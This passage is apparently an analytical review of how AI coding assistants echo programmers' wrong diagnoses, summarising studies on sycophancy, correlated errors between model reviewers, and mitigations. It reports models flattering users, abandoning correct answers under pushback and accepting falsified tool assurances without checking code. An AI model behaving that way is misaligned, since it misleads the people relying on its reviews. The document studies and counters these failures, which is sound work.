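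Scepticism may be least useful when the assistant repeats what the programmer already thinks. She can believe that the database is slow without trusting the assistant, because she already thought so and trusts her own judgement. If the assistant had blamed the delivery calls instead, she would have had to choose between her own view and the answer of a tool she considers unreliable. The student P23 faced this choice in the debugging experiment and rejected a correct diagnosis.

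If this happens often, distrust of AI would protect programmers from the assistant's mistakes but not from their own, and could make them dismiss a correction they needed. The surveys can't test this because they don't separate answers that agree with programmers from answers that contradict them. An experiment could measure each developer's general trust in AI, then show them diagnoses, some of which match their own. If the explanation is right, the developers who trust AI least would reject more of the diagnoses that contradict them, but accept the matching ones about as readily as everyone else.

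## Fewer independent opinions in software work

An agreeable assistant does less harm to a programmer who also hears from other people. In the order-page example, one colleague's question about the delivery service would probably have corrected her. The echo chamber therefore depends on whether assistants lead programmers to hear from other people less often, and on whether a second model can replace those people's views.

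### Whether programmers consult colleagues less

*AI Hasn’t Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 members of a remote software organisation that assembles teams for short projects. The researchers spoke to all 15 in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and to ten of them again two years later. In 2023, people hoped AI would help teams work together, for example by warning that a project was slipping or that somebody had gone quiet. By 2025, they mostly used AI on their own, to write code and documents. They still relied on email and chat to sort out misunderstandings, and one technical architect saw no major effect on teamwork.

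One engineer said in an interview that a feature which used to take a day now took about four hours, and that managers and teammates had come to expect this speed. His product manager could also build a rough user interface without waiting for an engineer. That may remove an occasion for the two to discuss the work, but the interviews don't show whether people talked less.

Karakun's blog post lists a study by Xiao and colleagues among its sources for the claim that heavy AI users have fewer mentoring interactions, but Xiao and colleagues don't report that finding. They relied on self-reports and didn't count conversations, so the study is weak evidence either way.

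More recent interviews do support the claim. For *A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI*, Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson (2026) interviewed 13 software professionals at four companies in February 2026. They conclude that developers increasingly consult AI instead of colleagues, which weakens mentoring and learning from peers. One intern saw this as a favour to experienced colleagues, who no longer had to answer basic questions. But the interviews recorded impressions, and the researchers deliberately recruited some juniors who had learned to program after ChatGPT came out and so had no earlier period to compare with.

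Ribeiro and colleagues also cite research by Salomon and colleagues in which developers asked AI first and went to their colleagues only for complex decisions and questions that needed context. This works if programmers can recognize those cases. The programmer with the slow order page thinks she has an ordinary database problem, so she would see no reason to ask a colleague.

Other sources suggest the opposite. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), a survey of 152 software professionals, suggests that AI complements advice from colleagues when people use it with discernment. It surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether they consulted each other more or less than before. *The AI Collaboration Paradox*, a blog post from the consultancy SEP, gives one team's account of its own work. The team reorganised its work around AI and says it now programs in pairs and groups and reviews code "constantly".

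The clearest measured change is a decline in human code review at the company that He and colleagues studied, though the company's push to double output could have caused this by itself. Xiao and colleagues cite two further large studies of GitHub Copilot. In one, developers' work shifted from project management towards coding. In the other, individuals contributed more code but coordination took longer, so people evidently still had to work with each other.

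Public forums are another source of outside views. On Stack Overflow, several strangers can answer the same question, and one may point out that the programmer is asking about the wrong thing. New questions there are easier to count than conversations between colleagues, but even a steep fall in their number would be hard to interpret, because many of the missing questions might have been repeats, and an assistant may have learned the old answers in training. Losing the strangers' answers would matter most for new problems and for questions based on a mistake.

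### When the second reviewer misses the same faults

Many teams now get their second opinion from another model. How much it helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss the same faults:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose a program has 100 faults and each of two reviewers misses 20. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 20% of the 20 faults the first missed, so 4 faults get past both. If the second misses 60% of those 20, 12 get past both.

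The second reviewer can miss 20 faults in total in both cases. In the worse case, 12 of them are among the 20 that the first reviewer missed, and 8 are among the other 80. A team that tests each reviewer separately would see the same score in both cases and not notice the difference.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that this is a particular risk when models from the same family write and review the code, because they share training data and other features. It also argues that a reviewer without a separate description of what the program should do can only compare the code with itself. Neither claim is based on measurements.

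*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well AI models found errors in 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean, divided equally between Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, 150 in total. In the main comparison, a fresh session of Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85. Both missed the other 65, compared with about 54 if their mistakes had been independent. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the errors but 69% of those that Opus had missed.

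Adding GPT-5.4 helped more than using Opus twice, since two fresh Opus sessions together found only 64 errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because a program compared the words in each review with a Korean answer key, and most of the Opus reviews in this comparison were in English.

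Opus scored about the same whether it reviewed the work in a new session or in the conversation that had produced it. But when it reviewed the work a second time in that conversation, it did significantly worse than in a new session.

A programmer who asks a different model for an independent opinion may also get new mistakes. Song attributes about 9% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. Most of these false alarms were claims that some feature or tool didn't exist, probably because the reviewing model hadn't learned about it.

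### Different models with the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer:

| Set of models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models on the Hugging Face leaderboard | 42% | 13% |
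| 71 models on the Helm leaderboard | 60% | 33% |

The 60% here is how often two wrong answers match, while the 60% in the two-reviewer calculation is how often the second reviewer fails where the first one did. Matching wrong answers are a separate danger, because two assistants that both wrongly blame the database seem to confirm each other.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A programmer who consults the two best models may therefore get opinions that are less independent, though still better, than those of two mediocre ones. Models probably share some mistakes because certain wrong answers are tempting, and people might choose them too.

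Asking more models doesn't necessarily provide more independent opinions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often went to a shared mistake. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time.

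Shared mistakes in code can be hard to recognise. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes 34 partly correct programs for a problem about which values on a grid are connected. They failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was to rely on overall properties such as the size of the grid and ignore how the values were arranged. Someone who saw only the test results could easily have mistaken the programs for independent attempts.

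### When a model judges its own work

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own output. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research on this and measured a closely related effect, using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It gave too little credit to more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

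A model's review of its own work can be too lenient even if the model doesn't recognise the work or favour its style. Repeating the same mistake in the review is enough. For example, an assistant that wrongly attributes a slow order page to the database will probably approve an index meant to speed it up, whoever wrote the index.

Song's experiment shows no clear sign of self-preference. On Python code that Opus had written, Opus scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. But Opus had planted the errors in that code on instruction, and it may be much worse at finding mistakes that it makes because it has a fact wrong.

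### How model reviewers treat reassurance

An AI model reviewing code often receives other tools' conclusions along with the code. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested what happens when those conclusions are wrong. They built a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it, and gave its notes to models that had to decide whether a C or C++ function had a security hole. Each function came in an unsafe version and a version that programmers had fixed.

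The researchers then falsified some of the notes. A false assurance claimed that the unsafe version already contained the check it lacked. A false alarm claimed that the fixed version lacked a check it had. In both cases, the model could find out the truth by reading the function. The table gives the results for one model, deepseek-chat:

| | False assurance about unsafe code | False alarm about fixed code |
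|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts with true notes | 75% | 67% |
| Right verdicts with the false note | 64% | 79% |
| Answers that disputed the false note | 28% | 80% |

The false alarms helped, apparently because they sent the model looking for the supposedly missing check, which it then found. An assurance gave it no reason to look. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, the model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the main problem was that it didn't check, much like a person with automation bias.

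Liu and Gao tested eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI. On the main set of functions, false assurances significantly reduced five configurations' detection of security holes, by 11 to 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce any configuration's accuracy. The pattern had exceptions, such as qwen-plus, which disputed assurances more often than alarms. False assurances didn't mislead it on the first set of functions, but they lowered its detection rate by 11 points on a later set.

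Telling a model to be careful didn't reliably solve the problem. When the researchers presented the assurances to deepseek-chat as claims it still had to verify, its detection rate rose by 18 points, but on new functions the gain was much smaller and not significant. Having the model check every note in a separate step and then showing it which ones the code contradicted worked better. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and not significant.

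The researchers invented the false notes, and real tools may make subtler mistakes. They also showed the reviewing models one function at a time and didn't test any from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Still, the result suggests how a second model could fail to help with the order page. If the first assistant describes the delivery calls as fast in its summary, the reviewing model may accept this without checking the loop.

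### Better than no second opinion

A second reviewer is still useful when its blind spots overlap with the first's. In the two-reviewer calculation, it reduces missed faults from 20 to 12. Many programmers work alone, or have colleagues who are asleep or don't know the library, so without a second model they would often have no second opinion.

Assistants do sometimes contribute new ideas. In 2023, a project manager told Xiao and colleagues that ChatGPT's plans were too general to use but occasionally included features the team hadn't thought of. A technical lead told Ribeiro and colleagues that he used AI to list options his team hadn't considered. Some of the teams in those interviews also use AI in group discussions, so that objections can come from both a colleague and the model.

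*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports better evidence from a field experiment outside programming. In it, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble worked on product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI performed as well as pairs without it. But developing a product idea is very different from finding a fault, and equal performance doesn't mean the AI would have caught the same mistakes as a colleague.

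Model reviewers surely find some faults that people miss, since they can read every line of every change without getting tired. It is less clear how many of these faults are serious. In the research that Kamalı and colleagues cite, reviewers who used AI found more minor problems but did not find a greater number of serious ones. Song's experiment had no human reviewers for comparison.

Colleagues aren't fully independent either. If the database caused the last three slow pages, the whole team may suspect it again. A model that hasn't been given this history could offer a more independent opinion than a colleague, as long as the programmer doesn't start by mentioning what the team suspects.

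## What programmers, teams and tool makers can do

No one appears to have tested a measure against the whole process that leads from a programmer's wrong assumption to her misplaced confidence. Researchers have tested measures against single steps, mostly on models or on people who weren't programming.

| Measure | Link it acts on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a question instead of stating a belief | The assistant's agreement | Tested only on models |
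| Asking for rival causes and a test that separates them | The assistant's agreement | Merely advised |
| Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's | The programmer's belief | Tested on other people |
| Writing down what would disprove the diagnosis | The programmer's belief | Merely advised |
| Saying what each step must do before seeing its code | The programmer's understanding | Tested with novice programmers |
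| Measuring the original complaint and testing against the requirement | Checking | Merely advised |
| Reviewing in a fresh session | Checking | Tested only on models |
| Using a reviewer who hasn't seen the assistant's argument | Checking | Merely advised |
| Highlighting code that will probably need editing | Checking | Tested with programmers |
| A chatbot that corrects misconceptions | The assistant's agreement | Tested with student programmers |
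| Training models to agree less | The assistant's agreement | Tested only on models |

A measure that is merely advised can still be sensible without a trial, and timing a slow page is one example. But nobody seems to have measured how many wrong diagnoses it prevents, or whether programmers who do it end up less overconfident.

### Asking instead of telling

The programmer with the slow order page can start by changing what she types. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, tested how much a prompt's wording affects sycophancy. They took 40 yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, none with a clear right answer, and had a model rewrite each one in ten other ways, including plain statements and statements beginning "I believe that..." or "The user is convinced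 that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two AI graders scored the answers for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and avoiding disagreement.

On the graders' sycophancy scale, answers to questions scored close to zero, and answers to the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher. Among those other versions, scores rose as the user sounded surer. "I believe" also produced more sycophancy than "the user believes", but this difference was much smaller. Part of the gap between questions and the other versions comes from how sycophancy was measured, because a question contains no opinion for the answer to agree with.

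The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy in answers to statements. The scores below come from a statistical model and are useful only for comparison. Lower is better.

| What happened before the answer | Sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.13 |
| The model received an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| The model turned the statement into a question itself | 0.16 |
| Another model turned it into a question and passed that on | −0.55 |

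The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary advises users to ask "Is X true?" instead of stating a belief. Changing "I" to "the user" in a prompt reduced sycophancy less than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The summary also says that future work could test prompts that have a factually correct answer. Questions about bugs usually have one.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families on about 42,000 factual questions. They added a right or wrong opinion to each question in 21 wordings. The most misleading wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut accuracy from 57% to 28%. This wording is odd, though, because it is close to a request to repeat the group's answer.

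The next most misleading wording attributed the wrong answer to an expert in the field, which cut accuracy by 16 points. So a suggestion in the third person, such as "Our senior engineer says it's the database", could mislead a model more than one in the first person, such as "I think it's the database". Models were least influenced by users who said they weren't very sure. Claiming expertise or saying that the answer was for an important project made little difference.

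Hedging may not be a reliable fix either. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. The models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" about 27 percentage points more often than with "Luna is the better choice, right?" A model can accept that either name might be better, which probably explains some of the gap.

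A yes/no question isn't always neutral. When users asked "Should I go with Luna?", models said yes 71% of the time on average, and users also asked the same question about the rival name. When users mentioned both names and asked whether one was better, models said yes only 31% of the time. "Should I add an index?" has the same weakness as the first question, since an index may be a reasonable idea whatever is slowing the page. An open question should be safer because it gives the assistant nothing to say yes to. In Seo and colleagues' tests, every model answered open questions more accurately when the user gave no opinion than when the user gave a wrong one, but this doesn't show how open questions compare with yes/no questions.

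### The order-page prompt, rewritten

"The database is slow, fix it" contains a diagnosis and an order but no measurement. A more neutral request would be:

> The order-history page takes about six seconds to load for a customer with forty orders. The code for the whole page is below. What are the most plausible causes? For each, tell me what I'd see if it were the main cause and what would rule it out. Then suggest a quick test to tell them apart. Don't change any code yet.

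This keeps what she observed and leaves out what she suspects. It also gives the assistant the code for the whole page, which contains the loop, not just the query.

She could tell the two causes apart by loading the page for a customer with only ten orders, which takes less time than writing the index. If the delivery calls are the cause, the page will take about 1.5 seconds, because each of the ten calls takes 0.15 seconds. If the cause is the database reading through the whole orders table, the page will still take about six seconds, because the table is the same length for both customers.

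Her suspicion may rest on good reasons, which the assistant won't see if she leaves it out. She can give the facts behind it instead, for example that the orders table has doubled in size since spring. But she would be choosing that fact because it fits her theory, so she should also look for one that doesn't, such as another page that uses the same table and loads quickly. A reply that lists possible causes will also take longer to read, and the assistant may add unlikely ones to fill out the list.

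Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested a related idea on six models. They had the models consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, which reduced sycophancy to almost zero without making the models ignore real evidence. Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. A programmer could do something similar to the first method by opening two new chats and blaming the database in one and the delivery calls in the other. If the assistant agrees both times that she has found the main cause, she knows that its agreement isn't evidence for either.

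### Why "are you sure?" is weak

*Certainty robustness (2026)* describes four possible reactions to "Are you sure?" The model may keep or abandon a right answer, or correct or repeat a wrong one, but the programmer sees only whether the answer changed.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 diagnoses, 70 of them right, and when asked "Are you sure?" it changes 30% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It then abandons 21 right diagnoses and 9 wrong ones. If 3 of those 9 become right and the other 6 become different mistakes, only 52 of the 100 final diagnoses are right. The 70 diagnoses it didn't change are no more reliable than the original 100, since 49 of them, or 70%, are right.

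These numbers are invented, but *Not One Belief (2026)* reports a similar pattern. Challenging models without giving them new information made them abandon right answers, but neither that nor repeating the question corrected wrong ones.

Models also differ in how they react to pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short exchanges with eleven frontier models about 760,000 times. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any work. A model's reaction to a bare challenge also barely predicted its reaction to a user who asserted the opposite. A programmer whose assistant keeps its answers under one kind of pressure therefore can't assume it will keep them under the other.

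It's better to challenge the assistant with a fact, such as "The query takes 0.05 of the six seconds. How does that fit your diagnosis?" If the assistant then changes its answer, there is at least a reason for the change.

### Why demanding criticism can produce invented faults

She could instead tell the assistant to find everything wrong with her idea. This may only make it readier to complain, however.

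Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight models 435 C and C++ functions with a security hole and 435 safe counterparts. In one condition, the models had to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines, and in another they had to identify potential violations. When they looked for violations, they flagged about 20 percentage points more of the unsafe functions on average, but also about 18 points more of the safe ones. Models often changed their verdict to "vulnerable" without finding the actual hole.

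The false alarms matter even more in real code, where most functions don't have a security hole. If 20 of 1,000 functions have one, looking for violations would catch about 4 more holes and raise about 176 more false alarms. At five minutes each, checking the false alarms would take nearly 15 hours. That may be worth it for a payment system, but not for a page that lists old orders.

Reassuring instructions carry the opposite risk. When the prompt said that correctly identifying safe code keeps development running smoothly and avoids delays, the share of security holes the models caught was 25 percentage points lower on average than with a neutral request. Teams that want fewer comments from an AI reviewer should be careful about saying so in its instructions.

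Models also report nonexistent faults outside security. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and faulty solutions to over 700 programming tasks. The models wrongly rejected more of the correct solutions when asked to explain their verdict and propose a fix than when asked only for a yes or no. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) attributes this to the request, because asking for a fix tends to make a model treat the code as faulty.

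That paper also reports that the model invented fewer faults when it first listed what the code has to do and then checked the code against each item. Jin and Chen suggest testing the proposed fix by running the same tests on the original code and the "fixed" version. If the original passes, the supposed fault was probably imaginary, although the tests may not cover it.

A programmer can combine these ideas in one request that asks the assistant to list the requirements, mark each as met, not met or unclear, and, for every fault it reports, give an input that makes the code fail. The request should also say that "no fault found" is an acceptable answer. The combined request is only a suggestion, because the studies tested only parts of it, and only on models.

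### Deciding before the assistant does

Cognitive forcing designs make people think or commit to an answer before they see or accept the AI's. The best-known trial is *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in which 199 people made decisions about food with help from an AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation.

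But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy thinking hard, so they may have been least effective for the people who needed them most. A company that chooses features by counting thumbs-up clicks would probably remove features like these.

A later programming trial, *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code for Enhanced Learning* (Kazemitabaar et al., 2025), compared seven ways of making novices engage with AI-written code. The researchers tested all seven on 82 people, then refined the best and tested those on 42. In the most effective version, learners had to say what the program needed to do at each step before the tool showed them the code for that step. The researchers measured friction, how well learners later solved similar tasks without AI, and how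 closely learners' views of their own ability matched their results.

Both trials dealt with people who accept an AI's answer without enough thought. In an echo chamber, the wrong answer is the programmer's own, so stating it before asking the AI may not help. The students in the debugging experiment wrote down what might be wrong before they opened the chat, and many still followed the agreeable chatbot's useless advice. Participants in the rule-discovery experiment also stated a rule before each new example, but the ordinary chatbot still made them more confident in it.

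The programmer should therefore write down both her diagnosis and an observation that would disprove it:

> I think the database query causes most of the six seconds. I'm wrong if it takes less than three.

A programmer who suspects that a query is too slow can write down, before timing it, how fast it would have to be to prove her wrong. If it takes 0.05 seconds and that is within her limit, she can drop the idea before the assistant can agree with it. If she hadn't set the limit first, she could speed the query up from 0.05 to 0.01 seconds and count the improvement as support. This takes a few minutes, and being wrong in writing can be slightly embarrassing. The method works less well for architecture, where it might take three years of trouble to disprove an idea.

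No experiment seems to have tested this note with programmers. Liu and Gao tried something similar to its first half with a model, which judged a function, then saw another tool's notes and reconsidered. This raised the model's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the notes were true, but did little to protect it from false assurances.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

The note only helps if she measures the right thing, which in the order-page example is the page load time the customer complained about. The index cuts that from 6.05 to 6.01 seconds, so she can see that it hasn't fixed the problem, however much the assistant agrees with her.

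She can turn the complaint into a test that the page loads in under one second for a customer with forty orders. This test comes from the requirement, and it still fails after she adds the index. A test based on the generated code might check that the query uses the index, and it would pass. She should therefore write the test before she reads the code, or ask someone who hasn't seen the code to write it. If the assistant writes the code and the test in the same conversation, it may base both on the wrong diagnosis.

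A programmer who wants a second opinion from a model should start a fresh session without the earlier discussion or any stored notes about it. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus did worse reviewing its work a second time in the original conversation than reviewing it in a new one. She should also leave out earlier verdicts on the code. Shahriar and colleagues told models that an automated analysis had marked a function as either safe or vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate for real vulnerabilities was 28 points higher after "vulnerable" than after "safe", but its false alarm rate was also 32 points higher. For GPT-5.2, both rates were about 10 points lower after "vulnerable". A message such as "I've fixed the slow page, please review" may therefore sway the review in a direction she can't predict.

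Programmers should also give the fresh session a specific claim to check. In Liu and Gao's study, when a note was false, printing the line of code that contradicted it beside the note didn't help, because the models didn't use the contradiction unless someone asked them to check. A separate checking step helped one model but doubled the number of calls.

A colleague can bring knowledge that no assistant session has, but may judge less independently after reading the assistant's argument. A reviewer who reads "Fix slow page by indexing the database" starts with a place to look and a conclusion. A team could instead show the reviewer the complaint and the code, ask what is slowing the page, and reveal the explanation afterwards. This is only advice. Good descriptions save reviewers time, and many reviewers already have too many changes to read, so teams should probably reserve this kind of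 review for changes that could do serious damage.

*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* includes further tools and practices for every phase of work with a model. These are untested suggestions from a survey of 22 developers. The researchers described a scenario for each of 15 kinds of bias, and for 14 of them more than half of the respondents said the bias harmed their work. But recognising a bias in a written scenario is easier than noticing it while fixing a bug.

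### What tool makers can build in

A tool can direct a programmer's attention to the code that most needs it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by giving 30 programmers AI code completions in three forms: with no highlighting, with highlights on the code to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, and with highlights on the code that a programmer would probably edit, according to a separate prediction.

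The programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits with the third form, and they preferred it. Highlighting based on the model's own probabilities was no better than no highlighting. A model may give a variable name a low probability because several names would be reasonable, and give a high probability to a line that is wrong.

This is one of the few measures that programmers have tried in a study and liked. But the study was about code completion, and highlighting wouldn't have helped much with the order page, because the index is good code that needs no editing. The doubtful part is the claim that the database is to blame, so a chat assistant would have to highlight its diagnosis and add a label such as "not measured". That design would need its own test, since general warning labels about sycophancy didn't reduce an AI's influence.

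Tools could also turn statements into questions automatically, as Dubois and colleagues did, though they warn that this could subtly change what the user meant. For example, "The database is slow, fix it" could become "Is the database slow?", which drops the request to fix it. A coding assistant might do better to keep the request and ask one question, such as "Have you timed the rest of the page?" The programmer can answer yes or no, but she will soon stop reading such questions if one appears before every small edit.

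*Invisible Saboteurs* has the most direct test of a way to counter a chatbot's agreeableness in debugging, but its corrective chatbot relied on a list of the planted faults, which an everyday debugging tool wouldn't have. Tool makers could use this approach where they know the answers, such as in programming courses.

### What model developers have changed

Since the failed GPT-4o update, developers have tried to make models less sycophantic by default. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company graded answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward signal in training. On its own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In the instructions it published for Claude 4 in 2025, Anthropic told the model not to open its replies by praising the user's question or idea. A model that follows this instruction may still agree with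 the user too readily.

Independent tests also suggest models have improved. Dubois and colleagues found GPT-4o clearly more sycophantic than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Parikh's tests, newer models also tended to react differently when a user sought agreement by adding "right?" The table compares how often models answered yes to "Luna is the better choice, right?" and to the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?"

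| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo: +4 points | GPT-6.1 Sol: −28 points |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: +7 points | Claude Sonnet 5.5: −39 points |

The user's preference can still sway the newer models, though. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" instead of the plain question, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after "I've settled on". Developers may have trained these models on requests like the first but not the second. Parikh can't tell, because companies don't publish enough about their training.

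So a model can do well on a familiar test of sycophancy and still give in when the user words the same preference differently. "I've settled on the database" could be such a wording, although the decisions tested were matters of preference, not fact. Huang and Zhang likewise argue against giving each model a single sycophancy score, because a model that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or giving in to the user.

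Academic researchers have tried to separate the two in training. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) split the reward into five parts, including resistance to pressure, factual correctness and staying true to the information in the prompt. This reduced sycophancy in five models, by up to 17 points on one test that used a kind of pressure not included in the training.

Better training may still leave mistakes that have nothing to do with the user. Seo and colleagues found that larger models resisted users' wrong opinions better than smaller ones but were no better at recovering from their own errors. A model that never flatters users could still wrongly attribute a slow page to the database because databases are a common cause. None of these tests measured whether programmers make better diagnoses with the newer models.

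### A routine for a high-stakes change

For a change to a payment system, or one that could delete customers' data, a team could combine the measures above. The times are rough guesses.

1. Write down the complaint as something measurable, the suspected cause and an observation that would disprove it (5 minutes).
2. Make that observation before asking the assistant for a fix (10 minutes).
3. Give the assistant the symptoms and the relevant code without the suspected cause. Ask for rival causes and a test that separates them, then run the test (20 minutes).
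4. Write a test from the requirement before reading any generated code (20 minutes).
5. Run it on the old version and the new one (5 minutes).
6. Ask a fresh session to check the change against each requirement, and reproduce every fault it reports before fixing it (20 minutes).
7. Have a colleague study the complaint and the code first and read the explanation afterwards (40 minutes of the colleague's time).

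The routine takes two hours in total. Suppose the team's first diagnosis is wrong one time in five and the routine catches 80% of those mistakes. The routine then saves time only if a missed mistake would waste more than 2 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8) = 12.5 hours. A mistake can easily waste that much time when customers are losing money, but not when a page of old orders is slow.

For an ordinary bug, the programmer could do only the first two steps, which take 15 minutes. Even if these steps catch only half of her wrong diagnoses, they are worth doing whenever missing one would waste more than two and a half hours.
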